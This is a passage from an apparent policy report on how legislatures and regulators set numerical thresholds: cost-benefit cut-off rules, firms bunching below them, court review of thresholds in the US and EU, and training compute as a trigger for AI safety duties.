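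A cut-off should be judged by the share of models near it that are dangerous, because the average share above it can be misleading. Suppose a rule covers 20 very large models, of which 10% are dangerous, and 80 smaller ones, of which 0.2% are. Auditing all 100 costs $1 billion and averts about $2.2 billion in harm, so the rule as a whole looks worthwhile. But the audits of the 80 smaller models cost $800 million and avert only $160 million in harm. Raising the threshold to exempt them would save a net $640 million. An agency that compares only the rule's total benefits and costs would overlook this saving.

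The F ÷ B rule works only if danger rises with the metric. If the share of dangerous cases is the same at every size, the duty should apply either to everyone or to no one. If the share rises with size, the more slowly it rises, the more precise the cost estimates need to be. In the invented figures above, danger rises in proportion to compute, so doubling the cost of an audit doubles the cut-off. If danger rose with the square of compute, doubling the cost would raise the cut-off by only about 40%. If it rose with the square root, the cut-off would quadruple. A poor proxy therefore makes the right cut-off very sensitive to cost estimates, which may be little better than guesses.

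For most new technologies, nobody knows what share of cases is dangerous. The ratio is still useful as a break-even figure, because a regulator would have to believe that at least that share is dangerous for the duty to be worth its cost.

### When firms respond to the line

Both formulas treat a firm's size as fixed, but a cut-off gives firms a reason to change it. Suppose a duty costs $1 million a year and applies to firms with more than $50 million in sales. A firm that earns 10 cents of profit per dollar of sales could grow from $50 million to $55 million. Its profit before the duty would rise by $500,000, but the duty would cost it $1 million, so it does better to stay where it is. It gains by crossing the line only if its sales can exceed

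threshold + F ÷ profit margin

which here is $60 million. Firms that could have reached anything from $50 million to $60 million stay at $50 million instead. The result is bunching, a cluster of firms just below the line, and a gap just above it.

Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, call the upper end of this gap the effective threshold, because no firm with less potential than that pays the tax. They argue that governments should choose the effective threshold first and then work back to the number in the statute. In the example, a legislature that wants the duty to begin at $60 million would write $50 million into the law. The firms in between would escape the duty by staying smaller than they could be.

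Besides honestly staying small, firms can stay under a tax threshold by splitting in two, reporting less than they earn, or hiding from the authorities altogether. Kanbur and Keen cite estimates that about 7% of Americans who owe a tax return never file one, and that about 15% of the firms in a sample from Cameroon were evading tax and had never dealt with the tax authority. Lawmakers usually deal with splitting by counting related companies together. Satterthwaite gives the example of Antigua and Barbuda, where the tax commissioner can add a related party's sales to a firm's own.

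The French labour market offers some of the best evidence on how much firms will give up to stay below a regulatory threshold. Many French labour laws, such as the duty to set up a works council, begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They used a standard economic model in which better managers run larger firms and, without the laws, the number of firms would fall smoothly as size increases. The excess of firms just below 50 employees, and the shortage above, show how costly managers think the laws are.

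Garicano and colleagues estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. In the published version, *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, they put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages were free to fall. The result therefore depends heavily on assumptions about the labour market as well as on the bunching. The loss also has to be weighed against whatever workers gain from the protections. Still, the study is strong evidence that a duty starting at a fixed number of employees can affect far more than the few firms with 49 employees.

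American securities law has a similar cut-off. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made listed companies pay an outside auditor to check their financial controls, but companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands never had to comply with that part. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, cites two studies that found drawbacks to this exemption. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that companies stayed small to avoid the stricter requirements. Some companies under the line invested less and paid more cash out to shareholders than similar companies that had no such incentive. Later research by Holder, Karim and Robin found that exempt companies' financial reporting was worse than that of companies only moderately larger.

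Bunching at one point in time can't show whether firms stop growing temporarily or permanently. *Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024) studies growth directly. Britain raised its VAT threshold repeatedly, so the same turnover could be close to the threshold in one year and well below it in another. The paper compares the growth of firms of the same size at different distances from the threshold, and finds that annual turnover growth slowed by about one percentage point as firms came near it.

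The British VAT threshold has been £90,000 in yearly turnover since April 2024. According to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, this is the third-highest among 38 developed countries when adjusted for price levels. The World Economic Forum's *How does VAT affect the behaviour of small companies?* (2015) put the compliance cost for a British firm at the threshold at 1% to 2% of turnover. At £90,000 that would be £900 to £1,800 a year, on top of the tax itself. Because the tax is larger than the compliance cost, the British evidence is a poor guide to how firms would react to a duty that involves only paperwork.

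Not everyone reacts to a cut-off, even when the gain is obvious. Kanbur and Keen describe research by Kleven and Waseem on Pakistan's income tax, which at certain points rises so sharply that a person who earns slightly more ends up with less. Kleven and Waseem found many self-employed people reporting incomes just above such points, half or more of them by Kanbur and Keen's account. They put this down to how hard it is to adjust one's income precisely. The number of firms just below a line therefore understates how many would like to be there.

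### Whether bunching is always a loss

Kaplow shows that when a firm shrinks to avoid a duty, this is not always a cost of the threshold, because a harmful firm that produces less may also do less harm.

The theory of exemptions began with Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, where tiering means placing lighter requirements on smaller firms. In their model, regulators tax firms for the harm they cause, collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money, and firms differ in their managers' ability. Kaplow objects that Brock and Evans let the government observe each firm's type. A government with that knowledge could in essence tell each firm how much to produce and would hardly need a size cut-off.

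In Kaplow's model, the government sees only how much a firm produces. Regulation adds a fixed cost and a cost per unit of output, and it reduces the harm per unit without removing it. The government exempts every firm whose output is at or below a cut-off. The most efficient firms produce more than the cut-off and accept regulation, moderately efficient firms produce exactly at the cut-off, and the least efficient firms produce less and are unaffected.

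A factory on the border between the first two groups makes 150 units under regulation and causes $4 of harm with each, or $600 in total. If the government raises the exempt level slightly, to 100 units, the factory cuts its output to 100 and escapes regulation. Each unit now causes $5 of harm, but total harm falls to $500, so society is better off because the factory avoided the rule. If regulation had been more effective and cut the harm to $1 per unit, total harm would have risen from $150 to $500, and the higher exemption would have been a mistake.

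Raising the exempt level also lets firms already bunched at that level expand. Society gains the profit on their extra output but bears the unregulated harm it causes. The exempt level is best set where the net effect of this expansion balances the effect of firms dropping out of regulation.

Compliance costs do not appear directly in that balance. By shrinking, the factory on the border would save exactly as much in compliance costs as it would lose in profit. When a slightly higher exemption leads it to shrink, the two cancel out, and only the change in harm is left. Compliance costs still have an indirect effect, since they determine which firms are on the border, but Kaplow finds that this can either raise or lower the best exemption. He concludes that a more expensive duty does not necessarily call for a higher exemption. If unregulated output is harmful enough, the best exemption may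 be zero however much the duty costs.

That seems to contradict the formula (F + A) ÷ b, in which a higher F always raises the cut-off. The formula holds if firms can't or don't change size, because then no lost profit offsets the saving in compliance costs. If they adjust easily, Kaplow's analysis is the better guide. The French and British evidence suggests that firms near a line do adjust, so before raising a cut-off because a duty turns out to be expensive, a regulator should estimate how many firms would shrink to escape the duty and how harmful they would be without supervision. An AI developer might likewise train a slightly smaller model to stay under a compute threshold. Whether the public loses depends on how the risk from the smaller, unsupervised model compares with the risk from the larger, supervised one.

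Exemptions can also move harmful work to exempt firms. Kaplow cites Becker and Henderson's study of American air pollution rules, which found evidence that production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that air quality suffered. Small firms may be harder to deter by other means, since a company with few assets can't pay a large fine or court judgment. If harmful work shifts to exempt firms, a cut-off based on the harm small firms caused in the past will be too high, because it leaves out the harm from the work that moved to them.

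Satterthwaite explains that the fixed compliance cost also drops out of the condition for the best threshold in Keen and Mintz's fuller model, which lets firms choose their size, while the government's administrative cost remains. A higher threshold has an additional benefit here, because firms that were bunching can grow and pay more tax on what they buy. Using Canadian data and a VAT rate of 15%, Keen and Mintz calculated a best threshold of $101,500, in an economy where small firms greatly outnumber large ones. Canada's actual threshold was $30,000, which the government had not changed since 1991.

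The calculated threshold would have exempted more than half of all firms. In all but one of Keen and Mintz's simulations, though, the firms above the threshold produced more than 90% of total output, so the government would have given up little revenue. That result depends on how unevenly output is spread among firms. If harm is concentrated in the same way, a high threshold can cover most of it while exempting most firms, but the Canadian result does not support a high threshold where a small firm can do as much damage as a large one.

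Keen and Mintz also noticed that there may be two good thresholds, one very low and one very high. Few firms are near the threshold in either case, so few have a reason to change size. A threshold in the middle distorts firms' choices most, because many firms could easily end up on either side of it.

### Sharp lines and gradual ones

A legislature can also reduce bunching by making the duty increase gradually above the threshold. Kanbur and Keen distinguish a "notch", where the full burden begins at the threshold, from a "kink", where the burden begins at zero and grows. Most VATs have a notch, because once a firm's sales pass the threshold, it has to charge tax on all of them. Almost all personal income taxes have a kink, since people pay only on the income above the exempt amount. Someone who earns a dollar above it owes a few cents and has no reason to avoid earning that dollar.

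Some regulatory burdens can grow in the same way. A supervision fee can be a percentage of sales above the line, and inspections can become more frequent as a firm grows. But much of the cost of a safety duty is fixed, because a firm just above the line still has to commission a full audit or appoint a safety officer. Kanbur and Keen point out that a fixed compliance cost has the same effect on a taxpayer as a notch, even when the tax itself starts gradually.

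A package of duties can still be spread over several lines. In the earlier example, a $1 million package that applied at $50 million in sales led firms that could have sold up to $60 million to stay below the line. If those firms are spread evenly over that range, they give up an average of $5 million in sales each. Suppose the legislature instead divides the package into ten duties of $100,000 each and places the lines, say, $5 million in sales apart. At each line, only firms that could have grown past it by less than $1 million hold back, giving up an average of $500,000 each. If firms are equally common at every size, the same number hold back as before, but the total sales they give up fall by nine-tenths.

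The calculation assumes that the ten duties cost no more when imposed separately than when imposed together. But each one comes with its own forms, deadlines and legal advice, and the regulator has to check ten cut-offs instead of one. Many small steps can also add up. Kaplow quotes research on Portugal by Braguinsky, Branstetter and Regateiro, who found that growing firms there face a series of small costs that together discourage growth, rather than "run into a solid wall" at any one size. This is harder to detect than the French pattern, because there is no obvious cluster of firms just below a single size.

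Regulators can also make a cut-off less abrupt by placing a simpler obligation below it. Many developing countries tax small firms on their sales and larger ones on their profits, which are harder to calculate. Wei and Wen (2023) model such a system and find that the best sales tax rate is a compromise, because a low rate draws firms out of the untaxed informal economy but also encourages larger firms to cut their sales to qualify for it. Japan had a similar problem after 1989, when it let firms with sales below 500 million yen, nearly 97% of all firms, calculate VAT as if their purchases were 80% of their sales. Firms whose purchases were below 80% paid less tax under this method. Satterthwaite reports that a study by Onji found firms bunching below the cut-off.

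A law can also make a cut-off less abrupt by applying the duty only after a firm has been above the threshold for several years, or by averaging the firm's size over a period, so that one good year doesn't trigger the full burden. Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed the danger of doing this where size can change faster than the rules take effect.

Kaplow also considers charging firms for the harm they cause, with separate rates for regulated and unregulated output based on how harmful each is. If both rates equal the actual harm, regulation can be voluntary, because each firm will choose it exactly when the reduction in harm is worth the cost. A compulsory threshold could then be set anywhere within a certain range of sizes with the same result, because no firm wants to be in that range. But a regulator can set such charges only if it can estimate the harm from each unit of output, and a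 regulator that could do this for a new technology would have little need for a proxy.

Without such estimates, the practical option is to set a few cut-offs, each based on the cost and benefit of its own duty. The F ÷ B rule already leads to this arrangement, which limits the jump in cost at each cut-off to the cost of the duty that starts there. Illinois partly departs from this approach by applying both the safety framework and the yearly outside audit in its AI law to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue. The audit adds to the jump in cost at that cut-off, and the rule supports placing it there only if it prevents as much additional harm per dollar as the framework does.

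## What makes a cut-off reasonable

The formulas for placing a cut-off give a single best value only if the legislature knows the costs and the harm exactly. With realistic estimates they give a range, and the legislature still has to choose one number from it. A company just above that number can fairly ask why the cut-off isn't slightly higher.

### The objection that every line is arbitrary

Applied to a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the objection runs like this:

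1. A law should treat two cases differently only if they differ in some way that matters to its purpose.
2. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is not noticeably more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26.
3. The law imposes duties on the developer of the larger model and none on the developer of the smaller one.
4. So the law is arbitrary at 10^26.
5. The same argument works at every other value, so any cut-off is arbitrary.

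The facts about the two models are hard to dispute, but the principle in step 1 is weak, at least if it requires a relevant difference between every pair of neighbouring models. If a 1% difference in compute never justifies different treatment, then no series of 1% reductions does either. Fewer than 1,400 such reductions lead from 10^26 operations to 10^20, which a single modern AI chip can perform in a few days, so the law would have to treat a student's project like a frontier model. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does.

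A legislature that applied the principle strictly would therefore have to regulate everyone or no one. A more sensible version requires a good reason for having a line in a certain region, but not a separate reason for treating each pair of cases on either side of it differently.

### Holmes's reply

The best-known answer to the objection comes from a tax case, *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky charged 20 cents per $100 to record a mortgage, but exempted loans that came due within five years. The company had issued $18.8 million of thirty-year bonds and had to pay about $37,600 to record the mortgage that secured them. It had little choice, because an unrecorded mortgage gave no protection against other creditors.

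The U.S. Supreme Court struck the tax down. Justice Sutherland, writing for the majority, pointed out that two loans could be identical except that one was payable in 60 months and the other in 59. He accepted that Kentucky could charge more for recording a longer loan, but not that it could charge one of these borrowers in full and the other nothing.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, joined by three colleagues. He argued that when the law distinguishes night from day or childhood from maturity, someone has to fix the point where one becomes the other. Any such point looks arbitrary by itself and might nearly as well be a little to one side. But because a line is necessary and there is no logical or mathematical way to place it exactly, he thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

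Holmes's argument has lasted better than the majority's. The Supreme Court quoted it with approval in *Village of Belle Terre v. Boraas* (1974), when it upheld a village's limit of two unrelated people per household. The majority's 1928 decision was also inconsistent with earlier ones. In a separate dissent, Justice Brandeis listed numerical cut-offs the Court had already upheld, including an inspection law for mines with at least six workers and a washroom requirement for mines where 20 employees asked for one.

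### What the reply excuses

Cost-benefit reasoning supports Holmes on the exact value. At a well-placed cut-off, the duty costs about as much as the harm it prevents, so setting the line slightly too high or too low loses little. In the invented figures used earlier, a $10 million audit prevents $10 million of harm on average at 10^26 FLOP, and the harm prevented rises in proportion to compute. If the legislature puts the line at 9 × 10^25 instead, it requires some audits that prevent only $9 million to $10 million of harm, and wastes at most $1 million on each. If it puts the line at 10^25, it wastes up to $9 million on each. The line's exact position matters little because cases just above and just below it are similar, which is the same fact the objection is based on.

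Uncertainty excuses an arbitrary choice of cut-off only within a limited range. In the same example, suppose experts agree on the cost of the audit, but their estimates of the harm it would prevent if a model is dangerous range from $500 million to $2 billion. The break-even share of dangerous models is then between 0.5% and 2%, which puts the cut-off between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A legislature cannot prove that 10^26 is better than 8 × 10^25, but it does not need to. It would need a different argument for 10^24 or 10^28, because no estimate in the range supports either.

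Holmes's reply is weakest as a defence of the metric. He justified the five-year line by distinguishing large bond issues on the money market from small loans to needy borrowers, so loan length was an imperfect proxy for loan size. A bank's ten-year mortgage for $3,000 would have incurred a $6 recording tax, while a four-year loan of $3 million would have incurred none. Kentucky could have based the line on loan size instead. Its own lawyer told the Court that nobody would seriously dispute an exemption for mortgages below a fixed amount.

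Holmes answered that an occasional exception does not make a law bad if its distinction is right in most cases. Kentucky's distinction may well have been, but that depends on how closely the length of loans there followed their size. The need to draw a line somewhere is not evidence that it did. A law that regulated AI models by the length of their names would also need a line, and eight letters would be no more arbitrary than nine, but name length is unrelated to risk.

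The majority also raised a fair concern about the size of the jump, since a borrower who extended a $1 million loan from 59 months to 60 owed $2,000 all at once. A misplaced line may do little harm to society as a whole and still be unpleasant for the borrower or company just above it, which is a reason to keep the duty that starts at any one line modest.

### Why laws use numbers at all

A legislature could tell officials to regulate whichever models are dangerous instead of setting a number. Lawyers call that a standard, and a fixed number a rule. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the two. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because someone decides in advance what counts as too fast, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard because a judge decides afterwards.

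Kaplow argues that the choice between a rule and a standard depends mainly on how often the question comes up. A rule costs more to write because someone has to study the problem before setting the number. A standard costs more to use because people have to guess how a judge will apply it, and judges have to work out each case. Suppose that researching a threshold costs $5 million, and that judging a case individually costs $250,000 more than checking a number. The rule pays for itself after 20 cases. A rule is therefore the better choice when cases are common and similar, and a standard is better when they are rare and varied.

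Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can have many conditions (South Korea's three-part test for AI safety duties is a partial example), and an official applying a standard might consider only one or two facts. Critics who call a numerical threshold crude may therefore want a more detailed rule instead of more discretion for officials.

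Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why even a good rule gives the wrong result in some cases. His example is a restaurant that bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban is over-inclusive, since it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive, since it lets in noisy people. An owner who made an exception whenever a dog seemed harmless would no longer really have a rule. The benefit of accepting these errors is that customers know in advance what is allowed and the waiter doesn't have to assess every dog. To judge a rule fairly, we should compare its errors with those that officials would make without it, since officials may be rushed, badly informed or under pressure from the companies they regulate.

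Frontier AI is one of the better candidates for case-by-case judgment rather than a fixed threshold. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a regulator could examine each one. A wrong classification is serious, whether it leads to a needless audit or lets a dangerous model through. The models differ a good deal, and officials examining a finished model know things about it that a legislature could not have known years earlier. Case-by-case judgment also keeps developers from planning a training run to end just below a published number.

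These arguments are stronger for deciding what to require of a model already under examination than for deciding which models to examine. Someone has to tell the regulator that a model exists, and a developer that is unsure whether its model counts as dangerous has an incentive to conclude that it doesn't. Individual decisions also take time, during which no duty applies, and a company can contest each of them. Using a numerical threshold to trigger a notice, and then judgment to decide what else to require, keeps most of the benefits of both approaches. The EU's AI Act comes close to this, with its notice at 10^25 FLOP and a presumption that the provider can contest.

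### What American courts ask

*Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999) notes that all laws classify people or things in some way. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires these classifications to be rationally related to a legitimate purpose, but judges apply this test very leniently to ordinary economic laws.

*FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) shows how leniently courts can review such cut-offs. A 1984 statute required cable television companies to get a franchise from local government, but exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership or management and did not use public rights-of-way such as streets. Companies that ran wires from a satellite dish on one roof to neighbouring buildings therefore needed a franchise if the buildings had separate owners, but not if one landlord owned them all. When a lower court asked for a justification, the Federal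 Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates cable, replied that it knew of none beyond those that one of the judges had suggested.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exemption anyway. The justices reasoned that a single landlord might bargain on behalf of the tenants, and that where owners were separate, the first company to install a dish might gain a local monopoly. Under the Court's test, a law stands if any "reasonably conceivable" facts could justify it, even if Congress never considered them or they are untrue. The Court added that judges should be especially restrained where a legislature has to draw a line. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called this test "tantamount to no review at all".

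Kentucky's mortgage tax would very probably have passed this test, and a state law with a compute threshold of 10^26 should pass it too. A challenger would have a better chance under the First Amendment. The cable companies also argued that the statute should get stricter review because it discriminated between speakers, and the Court did not decide that question. AI laws that require developers to publish safety reports could face a similar argument, but it would be about what developers have to publish rather than where the threshold is set.

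Federal agencies must justify a numerical threshold more fully than Congress must, and they cannot simply replace one that Congress wrote into a statute. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency must examine the relevant data and connect its decision to the facts it found, and a court cannot supply a reason the agency did not give. The federal appeals court in Washington applied this standard to thresholds in *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001). It required the agency to explain how its threshold related to the problem, but not to find the best possible threshold.

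Agencies sometimes fail even this test. The FCC once barred any cable company from serving more than 30% of the country's pay-television subscribers, a figure based partly on how many viewers a new channel needs to survive. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2009), the same appeals court struck down the limit because the agency had not properly considered competition from satellite television. A calculated number is thus easier to attack than an unexplained one in a statute, because a challenger can check the calculation.

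### What European courts ask

The main European cases concern the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users, at which an online platform counts as "very large". EU courts test such rules for proportionality, which requires a measure to suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. They also test for equal treatment, which requires an objective reason for treating comparable cases differently. In areas of complex economic and social policy, however, a challenger has to show that the legislature's choice was arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate.

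Zalando, a German fashion retailer, brought the first of these cases to reach judgment. Its site had about 83 million monthly users in the EU, but it sells its own goods alongside those of outside merchants, and only the outside merchants' offers make it a platform. Zalando estimated that about 31 million users counted, based on those merchants' share of the value of sales. The EU's General Court disagreed because a visitor can see an outside merchant's offer without buying anything, which makes sales a poor measure of exposure, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), a law firm's account of the case. The Commission could treat all 83 million users as exposed because nobody had separated those who saw the offers from those who did not, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

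Zalando also challenged the threshold itself, arguing that the number of users is the wrong way to identify dangerous platforms. The court held that the metric was not manifestly inappropriate, because marketplaces can sell dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the population. Zalando's complaint about legal certainty was more awkward for the Commission, which has the power to prescribe a method for counting users but has never used it. The court held that the law was clear enough, because platforms can choose any reliable method that does not underestimate their number. Zalando appealed in November 2025 on six grounds, including that the court had reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026).

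Amazon accepted that it had more than 45 million users and argued that the law should not apply to marketplaces at all. The General Court rejected all its arguments in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). Several of them were good questions about policy:

| Amazon's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Small marketplaces sell more illegal goods, because large ones protect their reputation | Even if large ones have checked carefully so far, they could still expose a large number of people in future |
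| A platform can dominate one country and stay below the line | Such a platform is less likely to create risks for the EU as a whole |
| With so few very large platforms, the Commission could assess each one | Nobody disputed that this would take longer and cost more |
| The Commission underestimated the cost | A legislature doesn't always need an impact assessment, and a faulty one does not make the law disproportionate |

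The answer about single countries leaves a gap, because a platform used by every resident of a country of 20 million people would not reach half the threshold but could easily affect a national election. The answer about case-by-case assessment is more convincing, but it rests partly on a concession. The court did not weigh the extra effort against the cost to platforms that might not need the duties. It held that a law is not unlawful just because a less restrictive option exists.

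Amazon had also argued that marketplaces cannot create systemic risk because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system. The court took "systemic" to mean risk to society as a whole. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, reads this as making reach and scale the deciding factors, though he thinks the comparison with bank supervision still holds in other respects. Amazon has appealed (MLex, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). The Commission won but has also appealed, objecting that the court should not have let Amazon challenge some of the provisions (MLex, *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission*, 2026). The rulings also matter to an AI company, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services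 Act*, 2026).

### Why a lawful number can still be a bad one

The case of Stripchat, a pornographic video site, shows that a decision can be lawful and still be far from correct. The site's owner, Technius, reported 31.8 million monthly users in the EU in February 2023. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Technius had started from a count of about 62 million visitors and subtracted 49% for people who looked at one page and left. The Commission found that the original count already excluded most such visits, rejected the deduction and designated Stripchat on the basis of 62 million users. The analytics firm that had supplied the data later revised its method and put the figure for the same period at 37.3 million, 17% below the threshold.

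In October 2026 the General Court still upheld the designation. According to ABC Color's *Justicia UE avala que Bruselas designara a Stripchat como plataforma* (2026), the judges held that they had to assess the decision on the information available when the Commission made it. That is a sensible rule for courts, since officials can't use data that doesn't exist yet. But it means the court could approve the decision without finding that Stripchat had ever had 45 million users. Crossing the threshold matters because breaches of the Act can cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to CNA's *Stripchat loses legal fight against EU tech label*.

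Lenient review has the same limits when judges look at the threshold itself. The Supreme Court said in *Beach* that equal protection does not allow judges to assess the wisdom, fairness or logic of legislation. A court that upheld a threshold of 45 million users would very likely have upheld 30 million or 60 million. Congress changed the threshold for stricter bank supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Either figure would easily pass the rational-basis test, so passing it is no evidence that Congress was right to make the change.

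Judges have good reasons to be cautious about overruling a cut-off. They see one company's complaint, have no staff of economists, and are unelected. The legislature and the regulator therefore remain responsible for finding out whether the cut-off works.

### Seven criteria

The cases and the economics suggest seven checks. Someone who had no part in choosing the cut-off should be able to do each one.

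1. The metric tracks the harm. Cases with higher values should be more dangerous on average, at least in the region where the line could plausibly go. One or two exceptions don't refute a metric, but a flat relationship does.

2. Someone can measure it before the duty is due. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. The Digital Services Act averages users over six months, which suits a duty to manage continuing risks but would come too late for a safety test before release.

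3. Outsiders can verify it. The estimates of Stripchat's audience differed by a factor of two, and the Commission had to rely on a private firm's data to challenge the company's own figure.

4. It is hard to game. A company can game a threshold by changing how it counts, which leaves the danger as it was. It can also change the thing the regulator measures, which may be harmless or even useful. In *Beach*, the cable companies themselves pointed out that an operator could add subscribers and keep its exemption by putting a separate dish on every building. The Court thought the cost of the extra dishes would limit this.

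5. The errors on both sides are tolerable for this particular duty. If the duty is a short form, it hardly matters that 99 of every 100 companies filling it in are harmless. If the duty is to stop selling a product, it matters a great deal. Missing a dangerous case is easier to accept where other rules still cover it, as basic duties under the Digital Services Act still cover smaller platforms.

6. The value has a stated reason. The reason can be a calculation, or it can be a list of the cases that the line should cover. Without one, nobody can tell later whether the number has become wrong.

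7. Someone can revise it. A regulator or legislature should be able to change the value when the facts change, and replace the metric if it stops tracking the harm.

The principle on thresholds that Bommasani and colleagues proposed for California partly overlaps with this list. Their advice to start from the desired outcome leads to the first criterion, and their advice to keep the metric replaceable matches the seventh. They also treat disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting as separate interventions that may each need a threshold, which fits the idea that tolerable error depends on the duty. In the principle, they do not mention gaming or call for a stated reason for the number. They address verification elsewhere in their report, through its general approach of "trust but verify", but apply it more to companies' safety claims than to the quantities that trigger duties.

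Two of the older thresholds give the criteria a trial:

| Criterion | Drone registration from 250 grams | Stricter bank supervision from $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the harm | Partly: heavier drones hit harder, but the pilot's skill and the number of people below also matter | Partly: larger failures do more damage, but total assets don't show how fast depositors can leave |
| Measurable in time | Yes, before the first flight | Yes, from regular accounts |
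| Verifiable | Yes, with a kitchen scale | Yes, auditors and supervisors see the accounts |
| Hard to game | No, but a lighter drone is usually safer | Partly: a bank can limit its growth |
| Tolerable errors | Yes, registration is quick and cheap | Doubtful: missing one bank can be very costly |
| Stated reason | Yes, the energy of a fall that might kill | No formula in the law |
| Revisable | Yes, by a new rule from the aviation regulator | Slowly, by act of Congress |

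Drone makers responded to the 250-gram registration threshold. In 2019 DJI, the largest of them, launched a model that weighed 249 grams. If the threshold is meant to reduce the harm a falling drone can do, making lighter drones is closer to compliance than to evasion. The threshold's errors are also tolerable because registration is a small burden. They would be much less tolerable if the same threshold decided which drones could fly over a crowd.

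The bank threshold does well on the measurement criteria, and nobody doubted which side of it Silicon Valley Bank was on. It does worse on the other criteria, and this matters more because precise measurement cannot make up for the lack of a reason for the cut-off or for an error that costs billions. The Federal Reserve could have used its discretion over banks in the middle band to correct such an error, but it did not apply the full set of standards to Silicon Valley Bank before the bank failed. The EU's AI Act relies on a similar power for models below its compute threshold, and how much protection this gives will depend on how readily the Commission uses it.

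## Training compute as a measure of risk

The AI laws of the EU, South Korea and the American states rely mainly on training compute as a proxy for the harm a model could do. The case for this choice has four premises:

1. More training compute generally makes a model more capable.
2. More capable models can do more harm.
3. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training ends, and others can check the figure.
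4. Only a few developers can afford a very large training run.

If all four are true, a compute threshold identifies the models most likely to be dangerous while there is still time to act, and nearly every other developer can ignore it.

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called compute the most suitable metric then available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny. In their view, crossing a threshold should lead to a notice to the regulator, then to tests and a risk assessment, whose results should inform which safeguards the developer needs. They argued that regulators should not choose safeguards based on compute alone, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk.

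The F ÷ B rule supports this limit. A notice that is easy to file can be worth requiring even if very few models are dangerous, but a burdensome safeguard, such as withholding a model from the public, needs much stronger evidence of danger than training compute can provide.

The expert report that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned also favoured the metric. Open Legal Blog Archive quotes its conclusion that compute thresholds may be the "most attractive option" for policymakers. When Newsom vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead of the cost and number of computations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues in response that thresholds are the best tool for reducing the burden of regulation. This is a good answer, though a partial one. Assessing actual risk is expensive,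 and without a filter regulators would have to assess every developer.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the compute thresholds of the time were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In her view, the thresholds also assume that we can predict which abilities appear at which scale, which we can't do well.

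Heim and Koessler could accept much of this criticism, since they too call compute an imperfect proxy. The main disagreement is over how imperfect a filter can be. Covering many harmless models wastes little effort if the first step is only a notice, but a filter that misses the dangerous ones has failed, however small a burden it imposes. The most important evidence since 2024 is therefore about models below the threshold.

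### Whether capability still follows compute

The link between compute and capability comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error falls as training grows. A simple version is

loss = floor + k ÷ C^α

Here C is training compute, loss is the model's average error in predicting text, and the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes. Researchers estimate k and α from experiments. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. The gain is small but regular, so developers can forecast a model's loss before training.

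Capabilities are harder to forecast. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article that favours thresholds, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. The chance of getting all five right then rises from 3% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. But if only a fully correct answer is useful, the jump matters in practice whatever its cause. Hooker is right that a compute figure can't be used to predict a particular ability, but a filter only requires that dangerous abilities be more common in models trained with more compute.

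The strongest evidence against even that weaker claim came in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, many of the models used considerably less, and the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training.

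California's total also includes later training, so most of these models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer, because one model above 10^26 operations is enough, and a reply to the LessWrong post points out that the largest Claude models could have used more than that. But the company would have to produce the state's report on a new model only for those above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold may cover many of the others.

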